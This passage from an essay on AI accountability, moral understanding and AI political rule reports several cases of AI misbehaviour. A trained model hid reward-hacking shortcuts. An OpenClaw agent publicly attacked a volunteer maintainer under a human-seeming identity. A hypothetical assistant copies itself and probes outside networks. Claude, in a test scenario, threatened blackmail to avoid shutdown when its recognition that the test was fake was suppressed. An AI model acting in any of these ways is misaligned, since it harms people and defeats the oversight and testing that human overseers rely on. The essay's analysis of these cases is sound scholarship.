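Google's training run points to the same problem. The penalty was a consequence, and it changed the model's behaviour, but the shortcuts became more common and harder to find. A sanction can therefore spoil the explanations that a forum depends on. People also react this way, as when Australian officials misled the Ombudsman, but investigators could compare the officials' accounts with their documents. If the penalty has shaped the main record of a model's reasoning, investigators have lost some of their best evidence. An agency that wants honest explanations would do better to check results independently, as an auditor would, and avoid penalising the written reasoning.

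### Companies and ships

Courts fine companies every day, although companies feel nothing. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is said to have complained that a corporation had no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that organisations and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and that under certain conditions either might be morally responsible for what it does. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Philip Pettit had given three such conditions, none of which mentions feeling: the agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes.

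List concludes that people should be allowed to use autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have designed the systems to act as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else. The second option amounts to the institutional reading.

The comparison with companies also overlooks the people in them. A company feels nothing itself, but fines work because its directors fear for their jobs and its shareholders for their money. When a company apologises, somebody in it can be ashamed. An AI system has no members, only an owner, and if a fine works by worrying the owner, then the owner is answering for the system's decisions.

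In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that societies need not wait for philosophers to settle these questions. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer to solve practical problems, and they think societies can confer some of these without the others. The law could make an AI system subject to sanctions, for example, without giving it a vote. Their best precedent comes from maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad and shielded by several shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. By the same logic, a court could seize an AI agent's working capital or arrest its software.

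They mainly have in mind agents without owners, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. They conclude that a simpler rule, requiring every AI to have a human or corporate owner or guardian, would not be enough, because owners can die or hide, and those who appear may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

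Their proposal would help people who had nobody else to sue, but only if the agent had some money, so legislators would have to require a deposit or insurance. Businesses might also shield themselves from liability by moving their riskiest decisions to an AI person with barely enough capital to satisfy the law. People already do this with companies, and lawyers have had some success in stopping them.

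Giving an AI system legal personhood would not help Denise, because the department can already pay. In government it might make matters worse. Leibo and colleagues mention that Albania's government claimed in 2025 to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement, as part of an anti-corruption campaign. A minister that cannot take bribes is appealing, but when a contract goes to the wrong firm, parliament will have to question whoever runs the software, and those people can blame the AI minister.

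### Which system did it?

Any sanction needs a target. A person is an easy target because one body holds the memory of the act, the motive for it and something to lose, whereas in an AI system these are separate.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and no company or system will acknowledge the one that authorised the connection as its own. It isn't clear whether the original assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

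They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish. "Thin" identity links each act of an AI system to some human being. "Thick" identity sorts the systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. On the institutional reading, Denise needs only the thin kind, and she has it because the letter names the department. On the strict reading, she needs the thick kind as well.

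If a court wanted to sanction the AI system that refused her claim, it would have to choose a target. The copy of the model that handled her file stopped running seconds later. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that every copy shares, may also be in use in hospitals and schools where they have done no harm. The department may have replaced the model twice before the appeal. The most sensible target is probably the post, meaning the model together with its instructions, its access to files and its authority to decide claims. A judge can suspend the post without deciding what kind of thing the AI is, though this is more like closing an office than disciplining an official.

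Updates affect explanations too. If Denise asks the new version why the old one refused her, it can only work from the file, like an official who has inherited the case from a colleague. Even the same version would remember nothing of the first decision beyond what the department had stored. So an agency that wants the program to explain a decision at an appeal has to keep every version it has used and a full record of the information each one received.

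Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create lasting entities that can be held liable. Their "A-corp" is a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can own property, make contracts and go to court, and an act counts as its own only if it carries the company's digital certificate. Because AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, they expect the systems in charge to share the certificate only with systems that have the same goals, and A-corps that choose badly to run out of money. In the long run, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with something to lose. People could still sue the human owners for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented.

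The theory depends on competition, which a benefits program doesn't face, since ministers decide whether it continues. Even in business, badly run A-corps could hurt many people before they failed. The certificate seems useful even if the rest of the theory is wrong, because it would identify the company that had acted.

### Is some unaccountability built in?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) doubt that any such scheme could make an AI system itself accountable. They argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, nobody can meet the requirements of accountability, however hard everyone tries. They coded 15 academic papers and re-analysed interviews from their broader project on accountability with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 had a technical background, seven had a legal one, and seven worked on the social side of AI. From these they identified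 20 conditions that undermine accountability, and turned them into a list of questions for auditors.

They think some of the 20 failures can be fixed. If no one in a company knows who is responsible for a system, for instance, the company can name somebody. Countering the pressure to put profit first would take new rules, which firms would resist. But they hold that one kind of failure cannot be fixed, because AI systems cannot experience punishment or remorse. In such cases, governments can only shift accountability to people by making them liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use.

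The interviews are better evidence of the problems practitioners face than of what is impossible. The questions were not designed for this study, and one researcher coded all the transcripts, though the whole team reviewed the results. Several interviewees assumed that nobody can sanction a machine. "We cannot put an algorithm to jail," one engineering manager said. Nguyen and colleagues remark that these interviewees did not give the legal or philosophical reasons that scholars do. The claim that sanctioning a machine is impossible rests, like Sparrow's, on the idea that an actor must feel the consequences. Bovens's definition, which Nguyen and colleagues adopt, requires only that the actor may face them. Another interviewee saw little sense in punishing a machine that nobody could rehabilitate, but engineers regularly correct models by retraining them.

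Their example is more persuasive. OpenClaw is free software for running AI agents with very little supervision. In February 2026, one of these agents submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog and social media accounts under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case, though they had chosen what they consider the most autonomous agent publicly documented.

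The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. It had explained itself in public and responded to criticism, which is more than many benefits offices do. But neither the explanation nor the apology named anyone Shambaugh could ask to switch it off.

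## Could an AI system understand what is at stake?

The OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh later apologised, but few people would conclude that the program understood what a public attack does to its victim. Premise 4 of the argument against automated decisions extends that doubt to every program and every decision. Whether the premise is true depends on what understanding involves, and people who agree that a decision-maker must understand what is at stake disagree about this. Some think understanding is a competence, the ability to see why something matters, explain it and recognise it in a new case. Others think it requires experience, so that nobody who has never felt pain, fear or loss could understand what it is to inflict them. A more demanding view requires exposure, meaning that the decision-maker could lose what the affected person may lose.

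### Seeing why something matters

The philosopher Alison Hills treats moral understanding as a competence. Suppose an official knows that stopping Denise's payment would do her serious harm, and knows why, because a colleague he trusts has told him both things. On Hills's view, he may still not understand it. Her 2009 account requires that he be able to follow an explanation of why the harm is serious and give one in his own words. He must also be able to work out from the facts of the case that the harm is serious and, if he already knows that it is, find the reason. He must be able to do the same in similar cases, such as that of a claimant whose epilepsy causes no seizures for months at a time.

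In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses why it seems odd to take moral conclusions on trust. One explanation is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgements. An official who signs whatever a program recommends takes its conclusions on trust, so he could fall short of this standard even if the program met it.

Hills's list does not mention feeling, and Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills therefore cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. But Sliwa herself takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, so experience is one way to acquire it. A program that acquired the same ability from millions of pages in which people describe losing their income would not obviously lack anything that this view requires.

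Researchers can test for some of these abilities. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Even the best models left out many of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026) replied in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models had written essays. When they had models write lists for 100 of the dilemmas, an AI judge found that Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists, GPT-5.4 88 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84 per cent. Their essays had scored only about 70 per cent.

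Zhu and Lazar then took 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers and counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers had raised. The models still had more than twice as many such points as the philosophers. The benchmark requires criteria to be general, but 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were not. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' essay scores by 18 points on average.

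One result suggests that the lists are not a very demanding test. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its essays scored only 53.5. Listing considerations is probably easier than weighing them and reaching a decision, which is what an official has to do. Zhu and Lazar say that a list shows what a model knows, while an essay tests whether it can organise that knowledge.

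The evidence about weighing is less favourable. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Irrelevant details sway people too, as the sympathetic defendant swayed the federal judges in Posner and Saran's simulated appeal. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models nearly always justified their choices with the kind of general principle that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked highest on his scale of moral development, and that most adults seldom use. Some models' justifications did not match their choices.

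*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. They also raise a related difficulty, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. If the wording of a claimant's file determines which standpoint the model takes, she cannot rely on how it weighs her loss.

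Where the law leaves discretion, an auditor could check whether an AI system's decisions reflect what is at stake for a claimant by changing one detail of the file at a time. Adding a child or a rent debt should sometimes change the decision, but changing only the tone of the claimant's letter should not.

### Knowing what pain is

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) denies that passing such tests would amount to understanding. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without inner experience. Véliz thinks algorithms are a kind of moral zombie, because they can behave as if they had morals while feeling nothing. She argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it on someone. She also argues that "entities that do not feel cannot value", so a program's values are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance,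 and the program cannot act for moral reasons.

The claim about pain is hard to apply consistently. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody thinks they should be barred from juries. Véliz could reply that they have known fear and grief. But then a decision-maker's experience need not closely resemble the harm at stake. Most of what a healthy official understands about multiple sclerosis must come from his own imagination and from what patients have said, which is also available to a program.

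Her claim about valuing is stronger, because the harm to Denise has to count as a reason against the decision, and a number in a table does not seem to be anybody's reason. Responding to the harm may not be enough, since a thermostat also responds to what happens in a room. Hills's and Véliz's accounts differ mainly on whether a program could respond to Denise's loss so flexibly, across cases nobody foresaw, that the comparison with a thermostat would no longer hold.

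Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, also thinks machines lack something other than ability. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A widower who tells someone that she will learn to live with her loss has an authority that a chatbot printing the same sentence lacks. This seems true of consolation and advice, but it is less clear that Denise needs an official with such authority.

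### What models report about themselves

Asking a model whether it feels anything proves little, because it has learned how to talk about feelings from people. So researchers have tried to find out whether models can accurately report any of their internal states. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if the model registers the state internally before putting it into words. A model's statement that it is a language model does not count if it says so because its developers trained it to.

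Lindsey plants a state in a model and checks whether the model reports it. The researcher subtracts the model's internal activity on neutral text from its activity on text about some concept, adds the difference to the model's activity while it is working, and asks whether it detects an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and almost never reported a thought when none had been planted.

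Later studies disagree about how to interpret this. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on open models, which often detected that something was odd but named the wrong concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to their input text, so they may only be detecting anomalies in general. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. In one experiment, the researchers altered the models' hidden activity while keeping the visible text the same, and the models' reports changed accordingly.

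Even on the favourable reading, the reports concern information, not feeling. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers found 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as frustration and desperation. Manipulating the patterns changed Claude's behaviour, but the researchers did not claim that it felt anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a character in a story. Representing Denise's fear without feeling anything would not satisfy Véliz, but on Hills's account it might be enough if the system also reasoned correctly from it.

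### Indicators of consciousness

Researchers can also examine how models work instead of asking them. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew fourteen indicators from several neuroscientific theories of consciousness. These are properties that would make a system more likely to be conscious. For example, according to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel from which many specialised parts of the brain can use it, so one indicator is a shared channel with limited capacity.

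*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers found no AI system with more than a few of the indicators of consciousness, but thought that engineers could already build most of the indicators. Their method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whether neurons or chips carry them out, so it cannot persuade anyone who thinks that consciousness requires living cells.

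*A global workspace in language models*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes something that looks like a shared channel. The researchers searched for patterns of internal activity that make Claude more likely to use a particular word later, and named these patterns the J-space. They make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the J-space altogether, Claude still wrote fluently but lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

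One example bears directly on what a decision-maker must understand. A user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without knowing it was dangerous. The patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared while Claude was still reading the message. In the version Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant, they appeared only once the model began to write a reply.

Anthropic also published outside experts' reactions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Butlin and Long, writing with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced. They take the results as evidence of access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and control of action, but remain highly uncertain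 about phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. They also point out that, in people, merely thinking that something is bad "does not itself feel good or bad".

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are more open to machine consciousness. They think that being conscious of something is having it enter the workspace, and that this could in principle happen in a machine. But they also note that Claude has no body to send it signals of pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of its conversations. So on one of the theories most favorable to machine consciousness, Claude could be conscious and still lack the acquaintance with pain that Véliz requires.

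Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, tried to combine the competing theories. They asked experts how likely various systems were to have each of 206 indicators, and worked out what the answers implied on 13 different views of consciousness. Their result for each system is a likelihood ratio, which says how far the evidence should shift someone's opinion:

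odds of consciousness after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The ratio for the language models of 2024 was 0.43. Multiplying starting odds of 0.2, a one in six chance that the models are conscious, by this ratio gives odds of 0.086, or about 8 per cent. Starting from even odds gives about 30 per cent. The ratio was 4.6 for chickens and 0.05 for ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist. Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the percentages, since the starting point is arbitrary, but they conclude that the evidence counts against consciousness in the 2024 models without being decisive. Newer models might score differently.

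Models did best on the views that emphasise intelligence and humanlike conversation. Chickens did badly on those views and best on the ones that emphasise having a living body. A chicken has very probably felt pain and fear, but it could not decide a benefit claim. Experience is therefore nowhere near enough for understanding, and Véliz has to show that it contributes something essential to a decision-maker who is already competent.

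### Something to lose

Advocates of exposure want decision-makers to have something to lose, as well as experience of past pain. Their examples are the juror who may one day stand trial and the soldier who may be killed. A machine would need something like a livelihood or a life, and it would have to be one continuing individual that could lose it. Current systems clearly fail this requirement. An engineer can restore a deleted model from a backup, run a thousand copies of it or replace its stored memories. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that when others can replace a system's history in this way, no single individual bears the consequences, even if the system has nearly all the indicators of consciousness.

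Exposure to harm may matter for equality, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue, but it is an implausible account of understanding. Engineers could presumably build a system that ran only once, depended on money it earned and could not be restored, but the prospect of losing its server would not teach it what it is like to be unable to cook a meal. A male surgeon who treats ovarian cancer will never have the disease, but he may understand what it means for his patients better than a woman who has never thought about it.

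### The judge without empathy

Suppose Denise appeals, and the judge feels nothing for anyone who comes before him. He knows from long study what losing money does to disabled people. He reads every page, listens to her, and notices that the report describes one of her good days. He gives full reasons for his decision. Judges can lose their posts for bias, misconduct or incapacity, but not for coldness. Few people who learned that this judge felt nothing would say that his rulings had never been binding.

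Véliz can say that the cold judge has presumably been hurt and frightened himself, so he has the knowledge of pain that a program lacks. That saves her condition, but it makes the difference between judge and program depend on past experience that plays no part in his decisions. The competence account explains much better why his rulings stand. It also explains what would be wrong if his coldness made him miss something, such as the shame behind a claimant's vague answers about washing.

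Courts may tolerate unfeeling judges only because nobody could identify them without prying into every judge's mind. Such a judge may also be one among hundreds, and a claimant who loses can appeal to a panel whose members are probably warmer, whereas a single program might decide every case. This is a serious argument for keeping people somewhere in the system, since a blind spot that affects everyone is worse than one that affects a single court. But it supports the institutional reading of the condition, and does not show that whoever decides a particular case must be able to feel.

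### What Denise can find out

Denise cannot directly know what went on inside any decision-maker, but she can reasonably assume that a human official has known fear and loss. She cannot assume this about a program, and a sympathetic sentence in its letter is no evidence of it. If legitimacy required felt experience, nobody could tell her whether the decision bound her until scientists had settled what consciousness is, and they are not close to agreeing. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* records that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent, and that in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asserted that AI systems were already conscious. It would be absurd for the force of Denise's letter to depend on such estimates.

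Competence is easier to check, because she or a tribunal can ask a program what the loss would mean for her, then change a fact and see how the answer changes. But a program may do better in a test than in real use. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it handled a company's email and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed him, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared early on in its J-space. When the researchers suppressed patterns of that kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. An auditor would therefore do well to hide test files among real ones.

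The same technique might let a tribunal see how the decision-maker reached the result, which American courts refused to allow in the *Morgan* litigation. An inspector could run Denise's file through the program again and check whether anything about her variable symptoms appeared in the J-space before the refusal did. It would be unwise to rely on this yet. Anthropic calls the tool imperfect, and Butlin, Long and their co-authors think it probably misses some representations that matter, because it can find only those that correspond to single words or parts of words.

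### A machine with claims of its own

If a program understood Denise's loss by feeling, it could suffer, and so would probably be a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Sparrow found the same difficulty in the idea of punishing a machine. To meet Véliz's condition, engineers would have to build something that has experienced pain, and the department would then use it to tell sick people that their money had stopped, perhaps 20,000 times a week. A human official who finds that job unbearable has at least agreed to do it, gets paid and can resign.

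A program that sympathised without suffering would not know pain in the way Véliz thinks necessary. On her account, the department could make its decisions about Denise legitimate only by employing a being it might be wronging.

*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes that duties to protect an AI system should grow with the evidence that it is conscious. Shiller and colleagues point out that people may mistreat conscious systems, or may give consideration to unconscious ones at the expense of humans and animals. A benefits office has no special ability to judge whether its program is conscious, and it would have a financial interest in deciding that the program felt enough to be a legitimate decision-maker but too little to have rights.

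Requiring only competence avoids most of the trouble, but perhaps not all. Butlin and colleagues mention Neil Levy's argument that access consciousness alone could make a being a moral patient. If Levy is right, a program that reasons well enough about Denise may have claims of its own even if it feels nothing. Those claims would be hard to identify, because nothing would be pleasant or painful for it.

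### Which version could be a condition of legitimacy?

The competence version is the most plausible condition of legitimacy if it requires more than fluent talk. The decision-maker must be able to see and explain what a decision will do to this particular person, even in circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for. It must also be able to change the result based on what it sees, wherever the law leaves room. The cold judge meets these requirements, but an officer who approves a target every 45 seconds does not.

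People's capacity to feel is better treated as a reason to prefer them for certain decisions than as a requirement for every decision. This reason is strongest for decisions to kill, because much of the horror of being killed by a machine is the thought that it doesn't know what fear is. It might justify a ban on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that every decision by an unfeeling judge is void.

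Most of the software in this dispute fails even the competence version. Robodebt's software only divided one number by another, and neither COMPAS nor a targeting system can work out what a prison sentence or a missile would mean for somebody. Leading language models are the only serious candidates. They can identify most of what philosophers think matters in a written dilemma, and at least one of them registers danger to a stranger before it begins its reply. But their judgements can shift for irrelevant reasons, some of them give justifications that do not fit their choices, and the evidence comes mainly from invented dilemmas rather than benefit claims.

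A department that wanted to rely on such a model would have to test it on files like Denise's, under the same instructions it would be given in use. Those instructions matter because a model told to refuse a fixed share of claims could not act on what it understood. If the model passed, premise 4 would be false of it, and anyone who still thought its decisions illegitimate would have to argue from answerability.

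## Could people legitimately hand political power to AI?

Denise lives under a government that she can help to remove, however badly the department treats her. The institutional reading relies on this, since somebody above the program has to answer for it. Suppose that voters, tired of ministers who say they only followed advice, hold a referendum and put an AI system in charge of the state. It writes and applies the benefit rules, sets taxes and appoints the judges, and nobody has authority over it.

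### What a referendum could give away

Thomas Hobbes thought people could legitimately hand political power to a sovereign. In *Leviathan* (1651), they agree with one another to obey it so that they can escape the dangers of life without government. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so no subject can accuse it of breaking its word. John Locke objected that this view assumes people are foolish enough to protect themselves from polecats and foxes by letting lions eat them.

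Locke's objection is about risk. A separate problem is that people who consent to someone's power do not automatically give up their claim to an answer. A patient who agrees to an operation can still demand an explanation afterwards, and voters can demand one from the government they elect. To put an AI ruler beyond question, voters would have to exempt it from answering to them as well as give it the power to rule. Denise might be able to waive her own claim to an answer, but it is hard to see how 60 per cent of her neighbours could waive it for her. Waldron's comparison with an estate agent supports the same conclusion, since being a client involves being able to question and dismiss the agent.

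Ordinary elections also bind people who voted the other way and children who could not vote, but that is easier to accept because another election is coming. In December 1851 Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte dissolved the French assembly, arrested his opponents and asked voters to approve his actions. The official count gave him over 90 per cent, and a second vote made him emperor a year later. The French had no way to vote him out, and he fell only after the Prussians captured him in 1870. Even honest counts would have shown only what voters wanted in 1851 and 1852.

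### Power that voters can take back

If voters can withdraw an AI's power, people who were children at the referendum get their turn to consent or refuse. Revocability also limits how long a mistake lasts. Suppose that an AI ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of going seriously wrong, perhaps through a faulty update, and that nobody can remove it. The chance that this happens within fifty years is

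1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5 per cent

and the country can expect about 11 bad years out of the fifty. If voters can replace the ruler within four years of its going wrong, they can expect two at most. Even elected politicians who went wrong five times as often would cost the country no more than ten.

The figures are invented, and a more reliable ruler would change the result. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the ruler nobody can remove produces only about 1.3 bad years. But somebody would have to know that the risk was that low. Researchers can estimate a medical tool's error rate from thousands of patients, whereas a country would have one ruler and no earlier cases to learn from.

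A legal right to withdraw the power is not enough. After thirty years, the people who knew how to run a tax office or a power grid by hand might have retired, and most of what voters read about the AI's performance might come from the AI. The constitution would still let them switch it off, but doing so would stop everyone's payments, including Denise's, and they would have little independent evidence about whether they should. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears a similar world, in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more. Such a government would fail the tests that Danaher and Lazar set, even if all its decisions were good.

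It also matters who can turn the system off. If only the company that built it can, the voters have handed power to that company, regardless of what they voted for.

Nations sometimes make permanent decisions, and people seldom call them illegitimate for being permanent. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867, and Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. But Russia could still govern the rest of its territory, and the German rule limits later voters to protect their ability to govern themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void because it uses freedom to give up freedom. A vote for a ruler that nobody could ever question or remove looks similar.

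### Knowing better and being in charge

Many people who want AI to rule would argue that it would rule better, much as a follower of Raz might, rather than rest their case on a referendum. The American philosopher David Estlund answered an older version of this argument, Plato's case for rule by the wise, in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Estlund grants that some political questions have right answers and that some people are better than others at finding them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor may know that her neighbour should stop drinking, but she has no right to order him to.

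Estlund needs more than this example, because someone has to run a state and it might as well be the person who knows most. He therefore adds the condition that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, where "qualified" means roughly that a person's objections are not crazy or vicious. Rule by experts fails this condition because reasonable people can always doubt the choice of experts. If only university graduates could vote, for example, their education might improve their judgement, but they might also share an unnoticed bias that does more harm than the education does good. A citizen could reasonably object on these grounds, so the proposal fails.

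Elections avoid the problem because they do not rank citizens by wisdom. Estlund does not think fairness is enough, since a coin toss is fair too. He thinks democracy must also tend to make better decisions than chance would. Knowledge therefore matters in his view, but only among arrangements that qualified people could accept.

### A ruler wiser than anyone

This argument is harder to defend when the ruler is an AI far more capable than any expert, for two reasons. The AI would rank above all citizens alike, so no citizen would have to accept that her neighbours are wiser than she is. Its superiority might also be much easier to demonstrate than a philosopher's, because people can check whether the drugs it designs work.

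The strongest reply to Estlund comes from his own book. He imagines that after a plane crash a flight attendant starts organising help for the injured and tells a passenger what to do. The passenger refuses to take orders from her. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it is wrong of him to refuse it, and a wrongful refusal doesn't exempt him from it. He calls this normative consent. If an AI ruler could prevent wars and most early deaths, voters who rejected it would seem to be doing something much worse than the passenger.

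But the attendant has authority only during the emergency, and only if there is no gentler way to save the injured. The passenger can also complain to the airline afterwards. If an AI could advise elected ministers, or run particular services for them, people might get most of the benefit of AI rule without giving up the power to govern themselves. Refusing to be ruled by AI would then not amount to leaving anybody to die. Ministers would sometimes overrule good advice and people would suffer for it, as with the officer who overrules an accurate targeting system. A supporter of AI rule who thinks refusal is wrong would have to show that this remaining loss is large enough to oblige people to give up self-government permanently.

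A doubt like Estlund's about graduates also applies to AI. Tests can show that a system cures more patients, but not whether a country should spend its money on cancer drugs or on Denise's payments. A system that is better at everything people can measure might still weigh such choices badly, and every copy would share the fault. This worry has some basis, since at least one model has behaved better in a test apparently because it detected that the scenario was fake.

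Somebody could reply that AI will be so capable that people will be like children by comparison, and nobody asks children to consent to their parents' authority. Mill made a similar exception in *On Liberty*, which allows despotism over peoples he considered backward if it aims at their improvement. But he worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and the people in power were the ones judging how wide the gap was. Supporters of AI rule can say that in their case the gap would be real. Even so, parents answer to the courts, and their authority ends when the child grows up, so the comparison can't justify permanent rule over adults.

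### Albania's AI minister

The nearest thing to an AI ruler so far is Diella, an AI minister in Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his cabinet and gradually take over decisions about which companies win government contracts, and he promised that this would rid public tenders of corruption. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the national information-society agency first built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government then raised it to ministerial rank.

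Diella was called a minister, but a presidential decree that month made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so on paper a person answered for it. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, because only someone eligible to sit in parliament can be a minister. When the new cabinet went before parliament, members saw a video in which Diella said it was not there to replace people. Under Bovens's definition, accountability also requires questioning, which the video did not include.

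The government initially gave few details about who would check Diella's decisions. A losing bidder would need to know why its offer failed and be able to appeal to someone who can reopen the contract. Software also can't remove corruption that happens before the bids reach it. If an official writes the specification so that only a cousin's firm can meet it, even a program that can't be bribed will award that firm the contract.

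A year later, the agency that built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). 24 ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says the investigation also concerns collaboration with a criminal group. In January 2026, Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* had already called the minister a smokescreen for a plan to divert public money. These are allegations, and they concern the agency's people, not choices Diella made. But they show why how trustworthy an AI minister is depends on the people who build and run it, even if the minister cannot take bribes.

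Rama still defends the project. At the United Nations on 25 September 2026, he said that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Gazeta Shqip's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB, Rama* reports that he described the answer as better intelligence in the hands of those who bear responsibility, and said this is not surrender to technology. If Diella works that way, it is a tool of Rama's government with a minister's title, and Albanians who dislike its decisions should question Rama.

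### The dispute of November 2026

Two months later, the people building the most capable AI systems were publicly arguing about handing over much more than procurement. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees there had come to agree that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep control. The reasoning resembles Estlund's flight attendant example. These employees think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they think people should use if they are statistically safer.

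Mills connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, and that society would need time to adapt. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

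Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a ruler's speed does not justify the loss of self-government. This is close to Estlund's position. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but says he has mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply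 did not address his earlier remarks.

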